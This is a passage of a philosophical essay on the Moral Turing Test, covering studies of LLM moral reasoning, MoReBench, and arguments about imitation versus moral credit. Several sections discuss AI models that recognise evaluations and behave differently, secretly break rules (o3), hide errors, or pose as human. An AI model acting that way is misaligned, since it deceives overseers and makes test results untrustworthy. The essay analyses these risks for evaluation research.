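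GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but its advantage in virtue was small. A median of −1 means that the typical participant preferred GPT-4 in one more pair than they preferred the student. The paper calls the overall effect large, but its measure reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4, not by how much.

Next, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant chose correctly in seven pairs out of ten, and 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed this test. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance.

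The success rate ranged from 82% for a passage about trying on a shirt in a shop to 58% for one about setting a fire. The fire passage was the only one for which the researchers could not rule out guessing, and only because they ran ten tests and set a stricter threshold for each. With 286 participants, 58% would be better than chance at the usual 5% level, so it would be a mistake to say that GPT-4 passed on that pair.

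To explain how they recognised GPT-4's passages, participants chose from a list of possible differences, and 70% picked word choice and 70% picked length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, although the researchers had asked GPT-4 for short answers. When participants explained in their own words, 68% said at least once that the machine's passage was more rational or less emotional. They gave these explanations only after learning that one passage was a machine's, so they may not have known what had guided them.

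Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have identified GPT-4 because its answers seemed better than the students', which is the problem that led to the comparative test. Their results give some reason to doubt this. GPT-4's advantage in quality was greater on the moral offences than on the breaches of convention. If people had identified it by quality, they should have been more accurate on the moral offences, but they were about 3 percentage points more accurate on the breaches of convention. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and there were only five actions of each type, but it fits better with the idea that people noticed GPT-4's style.

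The experiment compared explanations of other people's conduct. Participants never saw GPT-4 do anything that could help or harm someone, and unlike Turing's judge, they could not question it. The study shows that Americans in 2024 could prefer a machine's moral explanations to those of good philosophy students. That is impressive, but people can explain well why robbery is wrong without being honest.

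### A harder opponent, and what readers believe about the author

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. This removes one weakness of the earlier study, which had compared the machine only with beginners. But the judges were still rating *perceived* expertise from written words alone. A columnist's advice may be rated lower because he tells people things they do not want to hear.

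Comparisons like these depend on judges not knowing who wrote what. In a 2024 study also called *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked 230 people to read moral judgements by humans and language models, guess which ones a machine had written, and say whether they agreed with them. People preferred the models' judgements overall but were less likely to agree with judgements they *believed* a machine had written.

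This may partly be prejudice against machines, but a reader who dislikes a judgement may also decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same text to two groups, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did.

Aharoni and colleagues report that in a study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), a language model's advice influenced people's moral judgements to a similar degree whether they believed it came from a language model or a human adviser. People's beliefs about the source can therefore affect how they use advice less than their stated attitudes would suggest. Aharoni's participants said they were fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice, averaging 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, although they had just preferred an AI's explanations without knowing it. They did not rate the passages again after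 they found out, so nobody knows whether finding out would have changed their scores.

When people judge *conduct*, knowing that the agent is a machine can make them more lenient. Scheutz and Malle describe an earlier experiment by Malle and colleagues (2015) in which participants judged a choice to save four people that would kill another person as a side effect. Participants found the choice more acceptable when a robot made it than when a human did. They may have been applying a different standard to the robot rather than simply judging it more generously.

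This complicates the comparative test, because judges who don't know that one agent is a machine will hold both agents to the standard for people, while judges who do know may expect something different from the machine. For example, they might forgive the pharmacist for taking two minutes to collect herself before she called the ward, but not forgive the dispensing system for the same delay. The testers have to decide whether the machine should meet human standards or its own, and they can't settle that by counting the judges' votes.

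### Marking moral reasoning without a popular vote

Researchers can also ask experts what a good answer should contain and then check a model's answers against that. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote marking schemes. Each scheme lists 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether the answer identifies the people affected. Another language model checks whether the answer meets each one, and by this measure even leading models did badly.

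Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this result underestimated the models. They point out that the philosophers were listing everything a good analysis might mention, while the models were writing ordinary answers, which rarely mention everything. So they gave the models the philosophers' task, asking them to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas. The same automated judge then checked how much of each philosopher's scheme appeared in the model's:

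| Model | Philosopher's points found in the model's scheme | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers find relevant. That seems right, but the table also shows that this is weak evidence of good reasoning. The last four models are far smaller than the first three, yet Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either listing considerations is easy or the automated judge is lenient. The large models do clearly better only when they have to write an answer, which requires them to choose what matters and organise it.

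Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared in only one of the two schemes, the model's or the philosopher's. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the humans, 5,748 considerations were listed only by a model and 2,542 only by a philosopher. The models may have noticed more, or they may have included minor points that the philosophers left out. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations were unique, and its own schemes came out best, with 4.4 unique considerations for every one of the philosopher's. Each of its decisions had to match a separate comparison of the wording, which reduces the risk of bias towards its own schemes but does not remove it.

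Their strongest criticism is that 44% of the marking schemes did not meet MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote the schemes to meet it, the models' scores for ordinary answers rose by 18.4 percentage points on average. Much of what had looked like poor reasoning therefore came from how the philosophers had worded the criteria.

According to Zhu and Lazar, Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that people judged models' moral reasoning to be at least as good as humans' under favourable conditions, but that morally irrelevant factors could change the models' judgements. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that adding incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A dispensing system with this weakness might treat the same overdose as less urgent because the nurse asking about it had mentioned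 her bad day.

Grizzard and colleagues (2025) also found that models' moral judgements can correlate strongly with people's and still have substantial, stable biases. For instance, if a model rated every action two points worse than people did on a ten-point scale, its ratings would correlate perfectly with theirs, but it would condemn many things they accept.

Judging a written dilemma is also easier than noticing a moral problem. Rezaei and colleagues (2025) tested models on first-person video, where they had to use the physical and social situation to work out what people should do, and the best models did far worse than humans. The hospital's dispensing system has to notice that the entry is wrong and that a nurse is about to give the next dose, without a written description of the relevant facts.

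Experiments in which a model can act come closer to the version of the Moral Turing Test that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed, which is based on actions. Schoen and colleagues ran such experiments to test whether o3 would secretly break rules, but they did not put people in the same situations, so a judge would have had no human conduct to compare with the model's.

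## Whether being indistinguishable from a moral person is enough

Suppose researchers ran the action version of the Moral Turing Test properly. For a year, they put the dispensing system and several pharmacists in the same situations and recorded what each did. They then showed the descriptions to many judges, who could not tell which agent was the machine. Some philosophers think passing this test would make the system a moral agent. Others think the system could still be an imitation that deserves no credit.

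### Judging machines as people judge one another

People who think passing the test is enough can start from Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's point that we have only behaviour to judge one another by. The pharmacist's colleagues have never observed her motives, so demanding more from a machine that does the same things looks like prejudice.

The philosopher John Danaher takes a similar view of moral patients. Iglesias (2023), in *Ethical Biological Naturalism and the Case Against Moral Status for AIs*, quotes his claim that "performative artifice, by itself, can be sufficient to ground a claim of moral status". Danaher's claim is easier to defend than the same claim about praise, because mistreating a being that can suffer is a much more serious wrong than failing to thank a machine that deserved thanks. When moral status is in question, it therefore makes sense to err on the side of caution and go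 by how the being behaves.

People also know things about each other besides how they behave. The pharmacist's colleagues have brains like hers and grew up in much the same way, so when she acts as they do when worried about a patient, they have good reason to think she is worried too. A language model has a very different history, since its developers trained it to reproduce what people write, whether or not anything in it resembles worry.

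Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that long, varied and appropriate conversation was a practical sign of thought until recently, because only people could produce it. Language models have broken this connection. They use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind in language that gives too little evidence of one, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that some claims about a machine's psychology may still be correct. But the same conduct is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine built to reproduce it, so asking for more evidence is not prejudice.

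### What Bohn claims for the test

In 2024 Bohn defended the Moral Turing Test as a "good sufficiency test" for an artificial intelligence acting morally. This avoids the common complaint that the test would fail some who act morally. Huck Finn would fail the conversation version, and a machine with reasonable but unusual views might too, but failing a sufficiency test doesn't show that an agent acts immorally. Only a machine that passed without acting morally would be a counterexample.

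However, "acting morally" can mean only doing what morality requires, as Kant's shopkeeper does, which isn't enough to deserve credit. If passing the test shows only that a machine does the same, Bohn's claim is plausible but doesn't bear on whether the machine deserves praise. If acting morally also includes acting for the right reasons, the judges have to infer those reasons from the machine's conduct.

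Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn (2025), in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*, answered her. The comparison in Proudfoot's title matters because philosophers disagree about what success in Turing's own game would show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes the main readings, which would give the moral version quite different meanings:

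| Reading | What success shows about thinking | The same reading applied to morality |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist | There is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if one thinks | There is nothing more to being moral than behaving as a moral person does |
| Inductive | Success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain | Success is evidence that the machine has whatever makes a person moral |
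| Response-dependence | A machine thinks if the people in the game react to it as a thinking thing | A machine is moral if the judges react to it as a moral person |

Proudfoot defends the response-dependence reading of Turing, who called intelligence an "emotional concept". On the inductive reading, passing the test is only evidence of intelligence. Freire and colleagues also point out that Turing did not treat being indistinguishable from a human as logically sufficient for thought. Anyone who thinks passing the moral version is sufficient therefore needs a separate argument about morality.

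The response-dependence reading has odd results for morality. Judges from Huck's town would have reacted to Huck as a thief and to Jim as property, and if their reactions decided the matter, they could not have been mistaken. A defender could require better judges, who know the facts and are free of prejudice. But those judges would be better because they responded to the right facts about Huck and Jim, so those facts would decide the matter, not the judges' reactions.

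### Sullins and Coeckelbergh on appearing responsible

Sullins comes close to making the right appearance sufficient. He counts a robot as a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, it meets these requirements:

- **Autonomy:** no other agent directly controls the robot.
- **Intentionality:** its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention or predisposition to do good or harm.
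- **Responsibility:** people can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

Sullins gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. If we can make sense of its behavior only by saying that it believes it has a duty to its patients, it is a moral agent. The belief can be "merely apparent", and the robot does not have to be conscious. The belief, or the program that takes its place, only has to motivate the robot when it deals with moral problems. He noted in 2006 that nobody was offering a machine like this.

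Sullins defends this modest standard against Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that his laboratory's robot PERI was not a moral agent because its program determined whether it held on to a globe, which represented doing good, or dropped it. Sullins gives the familiar reply that people are programmed too, by culture, education and brain chemistry. This answers Bringsjord well, but it does not show that the three requirements are enough.

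Sullins also thinks people are right to praise both a guide dog and its trainer. One explanation he offers is that anything that performs its function well has a moral value equal to that of the actions it makes possible. But the dog's harness also performs its function well, so it would deserve some of the praise too. His other explanation is that dogs have desires and a well-being of their own. That is a better reason to praise a dog, but it depends on what goes on inside the animal, and a robot whose beliefs are merely apparent may have nothing similar.

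The requirement about intentions depends heavily on the observer. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people watched simple shapes move around and saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Sullins could reply that nobody has to explain the shapes' movements this way, because an animator moved them. But an engineer doesn't have to explain a language model's calculations by its beliefs either. Sullins would judge the system at the level of everyday interaction, where the nurses have no better explanation of its behavior. The system would then be a moral agent partly because the nurses don't know how it works.

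Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2009 that people hold others responsible based on how they appear, without first checking whether they have free will or consciousness. He therefore proposed ascribing "virtual" responsibility to robots that appear to be moral agents. His description of how people behave is largely right. *How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally* criticises Coeckelbergh, Danaher and Sparrow for making a robot's moral status depend on human responses, and concludes that this kind of account cannot explain moral status.

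Praise raises a similar difficulty. The pharmacist who confessed because the auditors were coming seemed conscientious until her colleagues learned her reason. They would then conclude that she had never deserved the credit, not that she stopped deserving it when they found out. People therefore accept that their own responses can be wrong.

A defender could redefine "responsible" so that appearance is enough. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* objects that Floridi and Sanders do something like this without explaining why anyone should accept the new meaning. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* describes a similar change in the word "thinking", which has become so separate from insight and wisdom that people can call a phone smart without meaning that it is thoughtful. People may similarly come to call machines moral without meaning that the machines deserve credit.

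### Could something pass without understanding?

John Searle's Chinese room is a possible counterexample. Suppose a mother who gave her son the wrong medicine asks, in Chinese, whether to tell him. The man in the room, who knows no Chinese, follows his rule book and copies out characters that advise her to be honest. He deserves no credit for the advice because he does not know he has given any. Aristotle would excuse him from blame for bad advice for the same reason.

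The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. A defender of the reply can insist that the man's head would then contain a second understanding, separate from his own. This is strange but not contradictory, so the example does not prove that a program can never produce understanding.

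In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes at the start of his thesis, Searle says that machines can obviously think, since people are "precisely such machines". He objected to the idea that running the right program is enough for thinking. A defender of the Moral Turing Test needs the reply about the whole system to be correct for every machine that could pass the test, including very crude ones.

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. It would pass any conversation test within that length, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence came from its programmers. If its answers were honest and considerate, the honesty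 and consideration would also come from the programmers.

One reply is that nobody could build a machine that stores an answer to everything a judge might say. Suppose the judge uses only 1,000 different words and says 30 words in the test. There are 1,000^30, or 10^90, possible sequences. Even if only one in a million made sense, that would leave 10^84, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that can pass an open-ended test must therefore work out its answers from much less stored information, as language models do.

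The reply gives a good reason not to suspect an actual machine of looking up all its answers. But it is also a concession, because the defender now relies on how the machine works as well as on its having passed. Stored answers are also practical in a narrow test. If a hospital always tested its dispensing system on the same six situations, the system could pass by using a one-page list of answers.

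### Someone who imitates a conscience

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon raises a human version of this problem. He imagines a completely unjust man with a perfect reputation for justice, and a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. Judges who went by reputation would pass the unjust man.

A defender can reply that judges should observe how people behave when they think nobody is watching. This would expose an impostor like the shepherd in Glaucon's story, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seize a throne. But it would not expose a man who always behaves well, even when alone, because he believes that a god sees everything and will punish him. As long as he believes this, he may do exactly what a good person would do.

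Aristotle might add that a man who acts well for long enough can become good. This does happen, and the man would deserve credit for what he did afterwards. But he would deserve it because he had come to care about other people, which his conduct alone might not reveal.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a similar gap in machines, using Drew McDermott's distinction between ethical reasoning, which works out what someone ought to do, and ethical decision-making, which involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. They think a machine could pass the test without being free to put its own interests first, as long as it could represent what acting freely means, so they regard passing as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. An agent that has never been tempted may still deserve praise, as the devoted pharmacist does. But a machine that can explain why someone should resist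 temptation has not shown that it would report an error when doing so went against its own interests.

### What the test rewards

The identification versions of the test also give a machine a reason to be dishonest, because it has to pass for a person to succeed. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that participants did no better than chance at telling three suitably prompted AI systems from humans. If a judge in such a test asks the dispensing system whether it has children, an honest answer will reveal that it is a machine, whereas honesty doesn't put the pharmacist at a disadvantage. The comparative version avoids this problem because a machine can pass it even if the judges know it is a machine.

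Arnold and Scheutz objected in 2016 that a test based on imitation is vulnerable to deception and poor reasoning, and that a machine could pass it while doing worse than it is capable of. They would have engineers verify the machine's design instead, which means building reasoning processes that people can inspect and use to reliably predict what the machine will do. This is practical for the fixed-routine version of the dispensing system, because an engineer can read the instruction that compares the entry with the cabinet's count and check that every mismatch triggers an alert.

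Verification is much harder with a language model, which has no readable list of steps, and nobody verifies pharmacists this way. These objections are reasonable, but a hospital can sensibly ask for more assurance from a product than from an employee. Even so, a proof that the fixed routine will report every error wouldn't give anyone a reason to praise it. Still, Arnold and Scheutz direct attention to why a machine does what it does, and credit depends on that.

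Thomas and Hussain's objection that the test examines talk is weaker when talking is the action. The dispensing system's report consists of words, as do promises, lies and confessions. A judge who reads the messages the system actually sent to the wards is therefore observing its conduct.

### Two agents who do the same and deserve different credit

The general argument against sufficiency does not depend on Chinese rooms or enormous lists:

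1. Whether an agent deserves credit depends at least partly on its reasons or its history.
2. Two agents can differ in their reasons or history, so that only one deserves credit, and still behave alike in every situation the judges examine.
3. Judges who see only behaviour must give both agents the same verdict.
4. An agent can therefore pass without deserving credit.

Suppose engineers build a version of the dispensing system that contains a detailed model of the pharmacist. In every situation, it predicts what she would do and then does it. It reports an overdose because she would, and it doesn't mention a patient's medication in front of the patient's family because she wouldn't. It also improvises as she would in cases nobody prepared for. If the predictions are accurate, judges cannot distinguish its conduct from hers.

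The pharmacist deserves credit because the danger to the patient motivates her, while the copying system represents that danger only as something that would motivate the pharmacist. If the engineers replaced their model of her with one of a colleague who hides his mistakes, the system would hide errors just as carefully.

A defender of the test might call this a difference in behaviour, but the engineers have changed the machine, not the situation it faces. Judges would think of this experiment only if they knew that the system contains a model of the pharmacist. They would then be investigating why the machine acts as it does, which is a good way to find out whether it deserves credit but is no longer the Moral Turing Test.

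Arguments about an agent's history also suggest that being indistinguishable from a moral person is not enough. In Mele's story, Ann and the brainwashed Beth have the same values and live in the same way, but only Ann is autonomous. If Mele is right, no test of how Beth behaves now could detect the difference, because it lies in what the dean's brainwashers did to her. Hew's criterion also concerns where an agent's rules came from, and two agents can get the same rules from different sources.

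A defender could resist the argument by rejecting the first premise. A classical utilitarian might say that only good conduct matters, and someone who relies on appearance might say that credit depends only on how people respond. Both would then have to accept, as few people would, that the pharmacist who feared the auditors deserves the same credit as the one who worried about the patient, at least as long as nobody could tell them apart.

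The defender's other option is to reject the second premise by arguing that having a reason is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Two agents who would behave alike in all possible circumstances would then have the same reasons. This is a respectable view, and Dennett's idea of an intentional system is close to it. But the defender must also deny that history matters. Even then, an actual Moral Turing Test would not be sufficient, because real judges see how an agent behaves in only some of the possible circumstances.

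### The facsimile problem in language models

The copying system is fairly plausible, because the first stage of a language model's training teaches it to predict what people write. A recent roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model may produce a good copy of moral reasoning without being guided by the considerations that make its answers right.

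Researchers can take a familiar case and change the fact that matters. This is a better test than asking more questions of a familiar kind, which a good copy will also get right. For example, philosophy students learn about a murderer who comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding. A researcher could keep nearly all of the wording but replace the murderer with a doctor who is bringing the friend an antidote. A model that still recommends lying is probably repeating what people usually write about the murderer. If the model changes its answer, that is better evidence that it is responding to the danger, though the copying system would change its answer too if the pharmacist would.

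Judges also need to see how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may be better at this.

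A model can recognise a test without being dishonest, just as students know when they are taking an exam. Recognising the test matters if it changes what the model does, as it partly did in Schoen and colleagues' experiments with o3. A dispensing system that reported errors only when it thought someone was testing it would resemble Glaucon's shepherd, who behaves differently once he can't be seen. If it passed its tests, we would learn little about how it behaves on an ordinary night on the ward.

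### Functional criteria for opaque models

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, separates how to evaluate a language model from whether it is a moral agent. He assumes that language models are not moral agents and places responsibility with designers, companies or regulators. He then asks whether a system is fit for work with moral consequences, such as driving a public bus. To be fit, it should reliably act much as a human moral agent would, respond to the factors that matter morally, accept correction, and explain itself to people's satisfaction.

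Brophy develops this into ten criteria:

- moral concordance, or behaviour that fits widely accepted moral principles
- context sensitivity
- normative integrity, or keeping to a coherent set of values
- metaethical awareness, which includes respect for differing moral views
- resilience, for example when someone tries to make the system misbehave
- trustworthiness
- corrigibility, or responding to correction
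- partial transparency
- functional autonomy, or operating independently within ethical limits
- moral imagination

A hospital could apply many of these criteria to its dispensing system. For instance, it could check whether the system changed its practice after a nurse showed that its alerts were reaching the wrong people. Brophy admits that some of the criteria are hard to measure, and he presents them as aims to work towards.

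His treatment of explanations is the least convincing part. He thinks it is impossible to locate coherent reasons among a model's billions of weights, so he would accept "sound confabulation", an explanation that makes good sense of a decision even if it does not describe how the model reached it. "Impossible" is too strong, since Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backwards from a user's answer. Confabulated explanations are also unreliable for predicting what a system will do next. If the system says it reported an overdose to protect the patient, but actually did so because the record was incomplete, the hospital will wrongly expect it to report an overdose when the record is complete.

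### Proof, evidence and trust

A test can provide evidence of moral agency without proving it. That evidence is weaker the more easily an agent could pass without acting for the right reasons.

Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that an agent acts for the right reasons and that it only imitates someone who does. Suppose also that 90% of agents with the right reasons would pass the test. Very few people could keep up a perfect imitation for a year, so let the figure for human imitators be 10%. If a person passes, the probability that she acts for the right reasons is

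0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

Machines that developers trained on human conduct might be much better imitators. If 80% of them would pass, the probability for a machine is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

These invented figures illustrate how passing the same test could be strong evidence about a person and almost none about a machine. If the testers added unfamiliar cases and concealed that it was a test, so that only 30% of the imitating machines passed, the probability for a machine would rise to 0.75.

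*When is any agent a moral agent?* rejects the Moral Turing Test as a litmus test and proposes mapping the nature and extent of an agent's moral agency instead. Such a map can show differences in the strength of the evidence that a single pass or fail would hide. For example, a hospital might have good evidence that its system recognises danger, weaker evidence that it acts because of the danger, and no evidence that it feels anything.

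Trusting a machine requires less than giving it moral credit. To decide whether to rely on the dispensing system, the hospital mainly needs to know how often the system will fail to report an error. Suppose the system makes 300 errors and reports every one. If it tended to hide 1% of its errors, the chance of this happening would be only about 5%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The hospital could then be fairly confident that the system hides less than 1% of its errors, and it could be just as confident about the copying system if that had the same record.

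The calculation assumes that future errors will be like the 300 in the sample. If the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the hospital cannot use errors that engineers planted in an obvious exercise to predict how the system will behave in ordinary work. The hospital should use errors from ordinary work instead, and find them by checking the cabinet independently so that it also counts errors the system did not report.
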